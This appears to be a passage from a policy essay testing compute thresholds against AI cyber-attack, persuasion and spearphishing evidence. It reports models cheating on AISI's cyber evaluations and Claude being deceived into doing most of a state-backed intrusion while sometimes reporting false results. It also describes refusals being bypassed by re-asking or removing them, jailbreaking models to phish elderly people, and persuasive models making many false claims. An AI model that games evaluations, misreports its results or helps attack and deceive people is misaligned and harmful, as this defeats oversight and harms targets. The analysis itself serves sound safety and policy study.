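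AISI built a cyber range, or simulated company network, called "The Last Ones" to test this longer kind of work. It has about 20 machines in four sections, and the attack takes 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model works alone, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI records how many steps it completes on average and how often it completes all 32.

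Because every step must succeed, the completion rate can jump when skill improves only slightly. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to succeed at each step 96.3% of the time to finish three attempts in ten, and 98.4% of the time to finish six in ten. The average number of steps completed changes more gradually, so it is a better measure of how much a model has improved, but the completion rate matters more for judging whether an attack would succeed.

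The test is easier than most real intrusions. It starts after the attacker has gained access to the network, so it doesn't measure how well a model can break in. Nobody monitors the network for intruders, the usual defensive software is missing, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also planted a route through the network, so the model has to find the route, but one always exists. AISI therefore concludes only that a model that can finish the test can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access.

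The test's limit of 100 million tokens could make models look weaker than they are. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, and expects that it would get further with more tokens. Cheating may also make a model's score overstate its skill, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

A single network could also happen to suit some models better than others. *RangeFactory* (August 2026) describes 1,148 networks that AI agents built around 287 different chains of attack. Leading models were much better at the early break-ins than at using one compromised machine to reach the next across several parts of a network. AISI likewise found that models often made quick progress and then got stuck.

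### From 16 steps to repeated completions

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps and never finished the attack. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

OpenAI caught up within a month. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later saved version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. That version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial control systems, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

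Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of their nine combined successes in 20 attempts about 18% of the time by chance. The completions of Cooling Tower make luck a less likely explanation. AISI concluded that its estimate of what the best models can do can change with a later version of the same model. Anthropic has not said how much extra compute the newer version took.

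AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and no planted route to the goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. But on 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

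The setup made these successes somewhat easier. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they had no login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limitations. The network had automated protection on its machines, but nobody responded to alerts, some Windows security features were off, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. It also had no cloud services, which most real companies use. The models' safeguards against cyber misuse were also off. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

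AISI nevertheless regards the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better software around the models, larger budgets or human guidance might improve their performance. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

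### Whether compute predicted the jump

The case for compute thresholds would be stronger if models' abilities rose in step with training compute, because a regulator could then predict roughly when a dangerous level of skill would appear. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues that Mythos Preview should not surprise close observers because its abilities were about on trend for its size and training compute.

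Ball gives no figures for his claim. Checking it would require the model's training compute and a curve relating compute to cyber skill in earlier models, and AISI gives neither. Anthropic has disclosed only that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The totals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are therefore unknown, as are OpenAI's totals for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models. Ball may be right, but outsiders can't yet use his claim as evidence.

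AISI does have a trend over time. For each task in a set of narrower cyber tests, it estimates or measures how long a human expert would take. It then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes with a given reliability, here 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. If the best models' time horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it is

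H(t) = H(0) × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time, d, at eight months, which implies a nearly threefold increase each year. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI couldn't determine by how much, because the longest task takes an expert 12 hours and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. There are also few records of how long humans take on tasks of that length.

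So the model was ahead of the trend by date, but it could still have been on trend for its compute, as Ball claims. Anthropic may have increased compute unusually fast, which would explain why a forecast based on dates alone missed the jump and would strongly support using compute as a proxy. But better post-training could produce the same jump with little extra compute, as happened with general reasoning between GPT-4o and o3. Cyber skill can also rise considerably within one model, as it did between two versions of Mythos Preview.

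Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra would test the claim better, because both are OpenAI models and attacked the same network, where Sol never succeeded and Astra always did. If OpenAI disclosed that Astra took several times as much training compute, the result would support using compute as a proxy, while similar totals would count against it. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026, which suggests that better pre-training contributed to its recent progress, but does not show how much of that came from extra compute.

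How useful the legal thresholds were also depends on these missing totals. If Mythos Preview took more than 10^26 FLOP to train and Opus 4.6 took less, the American threshold fell between the first model to finish the attack and one that averaged half of it, which is about as well as a compute threshold could do. If Mythos Preview took less than 10^26, the state laws did not cover the model behind the most important advance in cyber skill of early 2026. The EU threshold is ten times lower and probably covers both models, since Meta passed it in 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B. It would have triggered evaluations of both without indicating that one was much more dangerous.

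In practice, the warning about Mythos Preview came from tests of its abilities. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking skills, and shared it with selected companies so they could find and fix flaws in widely used software. AISI tested it through a voluntary arrangement with Anthropic, and neither the restricted release nor the AISI testing depended on a compute threshold.

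### A real campaign with human operators

AISI's ranges measure what a model can do alone, but most attackers can guide a model, give it tools and correct its mistakes. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. A real espionage campaign gives some idea of how an attacker and a model can divide the work.

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it had detected in mid-September, which it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

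Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Claude surveyed the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted through stolen data, all faster than any human team could. The operators chose the targets and built the software that divided the campaign into tasks. They gave Claude a false account of the work's purpose and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Most of the attack tools were ordinary security programs that anyone can obtain. Claude sometimes reported finding login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

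The 80 to 90% figure measures Claude's share of the work, not uplift, which is the improvement over what the operators could have achieved without it. A skilled state group could have run many of these attacks by hand, though more slowly and against fewer targets. Amateurs with the same model would have lacked the operators' software and experience. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI lets capable attackers do more, but weak evidence that it turns novices into capable attackers. The evidence also comes from Anthropic's investigation of its own product.

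Anthropic detected the campaign about seven months before it announced the first model to complete The Last Ones. Models that still failed to finish a simulated attack alone could already do much of the work in real ones, because human operators could get them past the points where they would otherwise have stopped. A threshold meant to catch the first model that can complete an attack alone would therefore miss the first one that materially helps attackers. The operators' approvals would also probably count as human oversight, which would put a campaign like this outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

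The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks have since targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from help with writing an email to a model running most of the operation, so readers can't tell from these cases alone how capable the attackers' models were.

Anthropic could investigate GTG-1002 because the operators used its servers, and it banned their accounts when it found them. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no company could have watched their activity or cut them off.

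### Open-weight models four to seven months behind

In July 2026 AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of cyber skill in open-weight and closed models. AISI tested the open-weight models GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

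V4-Pro did worse in the simulated network, scoring below Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been among the best at cyber tasks. AISI gives less weight to its network results because it has only a few simulated networks. It also made little effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter. Both open-weight models were roughly at the level that closed models had reached by February, before the jump to Mythos Preview. AISI cautioned that its comparison could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would repeat that jump.

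Another open-weight developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, soon came closer. It released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the model's parameters later that month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already completed it.

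| Model | Released or announced | Parameters | Average steps out of 32 | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models in the Kimi K3 comparison | By July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

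The size of the lag depends on the measure. By date of first completion, Kimi K3 was only three months behind Mythos Preview. By average steps, it was close to Opus 4.6, from five months earlier. It did much worse on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test of how far a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running any code it chose on the target, on any of 41 flaws. The best models did so on 20 on average.

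The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain the gap. A developer who distills a stronger model can copy only the kinds of answer that model gives, and the public versions of leading American models have safeguards against cyber misuse. If those safeguards work, they may slow the spread of the most dangerous skills while general programming ability spreads faster. Even so, an open-weight model that can sometimes finish a whole simulated attack is already useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

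Cost is a small obstacle. AISI estimates that an attempt using the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although repeated attempts help only if the model has some chance of getting past the step where it usually stops. Safeguards also did little to hinder the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times. Anyone who has a model's parameters can often remove such refusals altogether.

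### Which thresholds the followers cross

AISI and CAISI did not report training compute for GLM-5.2, V4-Pro or Kimi K3. For GLM-5.2 a rough estimate is possible. Z.ai said that GLM-5, the February 2026 model in the same series, has 40 billion active parameters and learned from 28.5 trillion tokens. If GLM-5.2 began from the same pre-trained model, its pre-training took about

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (2.85 × 10^13) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

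That is about two-thirds of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 7% of the American one. Later training could have pushed the total past the EU threshold, but Z.ai would have needed more than 400 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with the same number of active parameters. GLM-5.2 is therefore very likely below the American threshold and may be below the European one, yet it matched the narrow cyber skills of one of the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro would have needed three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 to cross the EU threshold and thirty times as much to cross the American one. Kimi K3's total is also uncertain.

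Algorithmic efficiency normally improves too slowly for a follower to match the leader within a few months on far less compute. If efficiency triples each year, close to the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a follower needs 69% of the leader's compute to match it after four months and 53% after seven. A threshold set at half the leader's compute would therefore still cover a follower seven months later. If the figure of 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP for GLM-5.2 is right, efficiency gains alone could explain how it matched Opus 4.6 only if Opus 4.6 took about 10^25 FLOP. If Opus 4.6 took much more, Z.ai must also have relied on other methods, such as distillation, better data or post-training aimed at programming and cyber tasks.

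A high compute threshold may therefore flag the first model to reach a new level of cyber skill but miss the later models that spread it. Testing the leading models still has some value, because it shows what other models will probably be able to do a few months later. When GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, Haigh used this lag to estimate that open-weight models with similar skill would probably appear during 2027. He advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

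## Disinformation: persuasion experiments across model sizes

Small models can already write political arguments that change people's opinions about as well as human writers do, and persuasiveness increases only gradually with model size. In the cyber tests, by contrast, only the newest and strongest models could at first finish a simulated attack. The best evidence on persuasion comes from Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and AISI. In two projects, he and his colleagues tested models of very different sizes on more than 100,000 people.

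### Single messages from 24 models

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 models write short messages on ten American political issues, such as border restrictions and foreign aid. Twenty-two were open-weight models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, and the other two, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were among the best closed models of early 2024. The researchers fine-tuned all the open models on the same 10,000 examples so that differences in post-training would not distort the comparison. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each issue, 720 in all.

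In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults each rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on one issue. Most first read a message written by a model, some read one written by a human, and a control group read nothing. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between people who read a message and those who didn't. Messages from a model of average size had an effect of 5.8 percentage points.

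Larger models were more persuasive, but with diminishing returns. In the researchers' pre-planned analysis, the effect grew by 1.26 points each time the number of parameters rose by a factor of about 2.7, which is 0.9 points for a doubling and 2.9 for a tenfold increase. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters therefore increases the effect by no more than going from 1 billion to 10 billion, although it adds ten times as many parameters.

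The preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), took its title from this pattern. For the published version, the researchers also tried other curves, and one that flattens more at the top fitted slightly better. It predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than one point over a model with 300 billion, the size they assumed for the two closed models, and that a model with 30 trillion would gain about 1.25 points. A power law would put the gain at up to 5 points, but it fitted the data less well.

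Persuasiveness may level off as models grow because the best models always wrote coherent messages that stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side, which left larger models no room to improve on these tasks. The smallest models often failed at them. When the researchers adjusted for these failures, size no longer predicted persuasiveness to a statistically significant degree. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they caution that some other skill that grows with size could be the real cause.

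This study measured size in parameters, but training compute can be calculated for some of the models. Qwen1.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, which took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Neither GPT-4 Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. Epoch AI estimates that training the original GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 125 times as much as Qwen1.5-7B. No model did significantly better than the human writers, and Qwen1.5-7B came close to them with a sixtieth of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

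### Conversations with 19 models

A chatbot can also answer objections, and a larger model might be better at that. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 19 models, 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated a political statement, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. With GPT-4o, a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message, and more than a third of its effect remained a month later.

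The models' estimated training compute ran from 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP to 4.6 × 10^26. (The paper calls this "effective compute", but its figures for the open models are simply 6 × P × D, with no adjustment for efficiency.) Across all models, the persuasive effect in percentage points followed

effect(C) ≈ effect(C₀) + 1.59 × log₁₀(C / C₀)

where C is a model's training compute and C₀ that of a model chosen for comparison. Ten times as much compute therefore added about 1.6 points, with a 95% range of 1.1 to 2.1. That is also the expected difference between a model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold and one at the American threshold.

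The gain was 1.8 points for open models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way, but only 0.3 points for models that companies had post-trained by their own methods. The data for the company-trained models are compatible with no gain.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.6 points |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 11.8 points |
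| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 10.5 points |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 9.1 points |

If the compute figures, which are outsiders' estimates, are roughly right, both models above the American threshold persuaded people less than the newer GPT-4o, which is below it. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and to differ in their post-training. When the researchers compared them within one experiment, the newer version was more persuasive by 3.5 points.

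The formula makes it possible to express other improvements as the increase in training compute that would have the same effect.

| Change | Gain in points | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 | About 2 times |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | About 28 times |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 | About 29 times |
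| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | About 160 times |

These equivalents are rough, because small changes in the slope change them a lot. Within the 95% range, the last one could be from 44 to about 1,900 times. Even 44 times is far more than the gap between the two legal thresholds. The second change in the table requires only a few sentences in the prompt.

### How a small model matched GPT-4o

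Training the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B, which runs on a good laptop, took about a fiftieth of the compute estimated for GPT-4o. With ordinary post-training for conversation, its persuasive effect was about 6 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making Llama more persuasive. They first fine-tuned it to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, which made no significant difference. They then trained a separate model, called a reward model, to score possible replies, using 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the participant's opinion had moved. At each turn, Llama generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With this method, Llama's effect rose to about 9 points, which matched or slightly exceeded that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

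In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that people can fine-tune very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. This slightly overstates the result, because fine-tuning Llama itself did not help, and the reward model that did was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. Anyone avoiding OpenAI would need an open-weight reward model, and the experiment does not show how well a small one would work. They would also need tens of thousands of recorded conversations with people whose opinions had been measured before and after.

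These qualifications matter little for a compute threshold, though. Llama gained 3 points with no change in its training compute, because the improvement came from a second model and from extra compute during the conversation. GPT-4o was well above the EU threshold, but its developer had no reason to expect that a customer would use it to improve another model's political arguments.

### The cost in accuracy

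The methods that made models more persuasive did so mostly by getting them to make more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion, but many of the extra claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims using a model with web search, after confirming that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% were accurate. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Using the reward model to choose replies lowered the share for the Llama models by about 2 points.

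The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that almost 30% of its claims would be false, compared with 16% on average. More compute does not reliably make models more accurate. Among open models with the same post-training, larger ones were more accurate, but in one experiment more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for Llama 3.1 8B.

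The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. A company that wants a trustworthy chatbot would see them as a serious problem, but a propagandist can use a false claim just as well as a true one if both are equally persuasive.

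### Newer models and expert humans

All the models in those experiments date from May 2025 or earlier. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people and compared some of them with real campaign videos. On one immigration policy, a conversation with a model raised support by 20 percentage points, while a video raised it by 13.5. These figures measure the share of people who ended up in favour, so they are not comparable with Hackenburg's. An earlier study with an older model, Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between AI and campaign advertising. Chen and colleagues conclude that general gains in ability have made models more persuasive.

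This is some evidence against the view that persuasiveness has levelled off. But the newer models differ from Claude 3.5 in post-training as well as scale, and Chen and colleagues give no compute figures, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two. The ranking of the models also varied with the instructions. Telling the models to argue with information made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. The 28-fold equivalent in the table above may therefore not hold for every newer model.

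In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint that has since been revised, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had leading models compete with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Measured against a control conversation, the models also raised over three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

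The experiment did not directly test the effect of scale. All six models were leading closed ones, and the researchers neither varied their size nor reported their training compute. Their findings about why the models were more persuasive suggest that scale may not be the main factor. The models wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, the models' lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. A small model can also write faster than any human, but the experiment included no small models, so it does not show whether one could fill its replies with equally relevant claims.

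When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. So a single conversation is unlikely to decide someone's vote months afterwards, though repeated conversations might have more influence.

### From one reader to a whole campaign

Participants in all these experiments were paid to read a message or talk with a model. A disinformation campaign has to find its own audience, which requires a lot of material, accounts to post it from, and ways to get people to see it. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that the Russian operation around the 2016 US election, at its height, had about 400 people publishing almost 1,000 items a week through 470 pages, accounts and groups. The operation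 reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, but researchers still disagree about how much influence it had.

A language model can do much of the writing in a disinformation campaign. It can also reword a claim many times for different accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains that this is useful because people are more inclined to believe a claim they have seen before. The computing power for this is cheap. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimates that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could run networks of fake accounts on consumer hardware. It is harder to get accounts that platforms do not block and readers who pay attention, and a better model helps only to a limited extent with either.

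Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how strongly it persuades each person, so reach can matter more than persuasiveness. On the scaling curve for conversations, ten times as much training compute would raise an effect of 9 points to about 10.6, an increase of 18%, which is much less than a campaign could gain by reaching ten times as many people. Most campaigns also rely on posts and articles, for which the returns to model size diminish most. They may come to rely on these less, since some influence operations reportedly now use AI to hold conversations with the public.

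DC Weekly, a website that belonged to a Russian influence network, posed as an American news outlet. It mixed invented stories, many about corruption in Ukraine, with a steady supply of ordinary political news that made the site look genuine. Its operators copied that news from other sites with few changes until 20 September 2023, when they began using a language model to rewrite articles with a chosen political slant and AI to score which articles were worth copying.

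In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared 22,889 of the site's articles from before and after the change, covering April to November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. They based this figure on the site's busier months because its operators had published much less in the two months before the change, which would have exaggerated the increase. The articles also covered a wider range of topics. The operators could now take stories from Fox News or translate them from Russian state media, instead of depending on a few partisan sites that already had the right slant.

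To measure persuasion, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the change and ten from after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. So the model let the operators publish more without losing quality, but did not make individual articles more convincing. Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that something else in the operation changed at the same time. The comparison also covers only the site's routine news, not the invented stories that spread. Tens of thousands of social media users and some members of Congress repeated one of these, a false story that President Zelensky had bought yachts.

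The model was GPT-3, according to a software-generated note left by mistake in a published article. Its training compute was 32 times below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and more than 300 times below the American one. The note may be imprecise, since models often describe themselves wrongly and OpenAI was already selling newer ones. GPT-3.5, at an estimated 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, would still be four times below the EU threshold and almost 40 times below the American one. Of OpenAI's language models at the time, only GPT-4 was above the EU threshold, and none was above the American one.

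### Whether compute thresholds were meant for this harm

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that DC Weekly is the wrong test. Transformer defends thresholds only for "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models do not yet have. It accepts that thresholds are poorly suited to some harms that models already cause, such as nonconsensual sexual images and racial bias. It doesn't mention disinformation, but the same reasoning applies. A propaganda site was using a language model a year before the essay was published, so it was already too late for a threshold to catch the first such use.

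The reply works for the American state laws, which do not cover disinformation, but less well for the EU, which lists disinformation among the systemic risks that its 10^25 threshold is meant to help identify.

In 2024, a model that persuades better than any human was still only an anticipated form of this harm, but leading AI companies had begun to include persuasion in their plans for testing dangerous abilities. If that skill had first appeared suddenly in the very largest models, a compute threshold would have been a good way to choose which models to test. Models have since beaten expert debaters in text conversations. One of them was a version of GPT-4o, whose estimated compute is above the EU threshold but below the American one, so only the EU threshold would have selected it for testing.

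But in the experiments that do vary scale, persuasiveness rose without a jump, by a point or two for each tenfold increase in compute. Simple changes to a prompt or to how replies were chosen often added more. A compute threshold therefore would not separate persuasive models from unpersuasive ones.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this. A regulator would have to set it near 10^23 FLOP to cover GPT-3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen1.5-7B, and more than 200 models had passed that level by mid-2025. Testing them all for persuasion would probably show that most could write a competent political message, but the regulator still would not know which of them a propagandist was using.

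## Spearphishing: a trial on human subjects and the cost of a campaign

Ordinary phishing sends one deceptive message to thousands of people and succeeds if a few of them respond. Spearphishing tailors each message to one target. This works better, but someone has to research each target first, and the cost of that research limits how many people an attacker can pursue. A language model could make spearphishing messages more convincing, cheaper to produce, or both, and the evidence is stronger that it makes them cheaper.

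### Click rates in the 2024 trial

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, late 2024) describes the best-known experiment. The researchers recruited 101 people in and around universities, randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25, sent them simulated phishing emails and recorded who clicked on a link. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and learned only afterwards that the study was about phishing.

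| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated AI | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

In the automated group, OpenAI's GPT-4o collected public information about each person and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email. The information was accurate and useful for 88% of targets and was about the wrong person for 4%. In the last group, a researcher could correct the AI's work before the email went out. The researchers changed the text of about half of these emails, mostly by a word or two, with no clear effect on the click rate.

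Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's estimated training compute, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, lies between the EU and American thresholds. Anthropic has not published a total for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model came out a month after GPT-4o and scored close to it on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so its total may have been similar, but that is a guess. If it was similar, the two models would have qualified for testing only under the EU threshold.

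The trial clearly shows that the AI emails did better than the ordinary one, but it is too small to show that they matched the experts' emails. With groups of this size, the true difference could be as much as 28 percentage points in either direction. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link covered far more text than intended. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13, so the experts might have done worse without this error. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person.

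Clicking is only the first step in a fraud, and the trial did not measure how many people would then have handed over a password or money. But only 60 of the 101 participants showed any sign of activity after signing up, so the click rates among people who read their email may have been higher.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by the same group, in which GPT-4 needed human help to match experts. The researchers judged that 71% of the automated emails in 2024 needed no changes, compared with 25% in 2023. GPT-4's estimated training compute was already twice the EU threshold, so the threshold did not mark the point at which automated emails caught up with human ones.

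### Cheaper messages and the break-even point

When the researchers did the AI's work by hand for four targets, it took them about 34 minutes per person. The automated version cost about four cents per email. To see what this means for an attacker's income, Heiding and colleagues used a simple model in which the expected profit from one email is

profit = m × p × q − c

Here m is the money from a successful fraud, p is the probability that the target clicks, q is the probability that a click leads to payment, and c is the cost of the email, including labour. An attacker who spends F on building the system breaks even after

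N = F / (m × p × q − c)

emails. The researchers set m at $136 and F at $16,120, which is 260 hours of an engineer's time. They put p at 53.8%, the click rate for automated emails. Computing, sending and one minute of labour at an average Russian wage bring c to about 14 cents. If 2.35% of clicks lead to payment, each email earns about $1.58 and the attacker breaks even after 10,213 emails. If 7.9% do, 2,859 emails are enough, and at 0.6% it takes 54,123.

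An email written by an expert who spends half an hour on each target at the same wage costs about $2.75. At the middle value of q, the expert loses about a dollar per email, despite an almost identical click rate. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), repeats the original click rates and the estimate that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

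The size of that advantage is doubtful. The researchers had no credible figures for fraud, so they took their values of q from legitimate online marketing. They also left out the time needed to turn a click into money, so all the profit estimates are probably too high. The comparison with experts is uneven because it assumes half an hour of labour for every recipient, although the experts in the trial sent all their recipients the same email. Half an hour of labour spread over 24 people costs about 11 cents per person, close to the AI's cost. Automation therefore helps most when the targets are too different for one message to suit them all.

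### Trials since 2024

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a follow-up with older adults. (Jailbreaking a model means getting it past its safeguards.) The researchers sent 268 emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California, and twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. The 91 emails from Meta's models got eight clicks, the 83 from xAI's Grok got three, the 22 from Claude got one, and the 73 from DeepSeek and OpenAI models got none.

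The rate is much lower than in the 2024 trial, but the two are hard to compare. The older adults received emails based on general templates, without individual research. They also knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. No group received human-written messages, so the trial does not measure uplift. The numbers are too small to rank the models, although there is no sign that the strongest models were the most successful.

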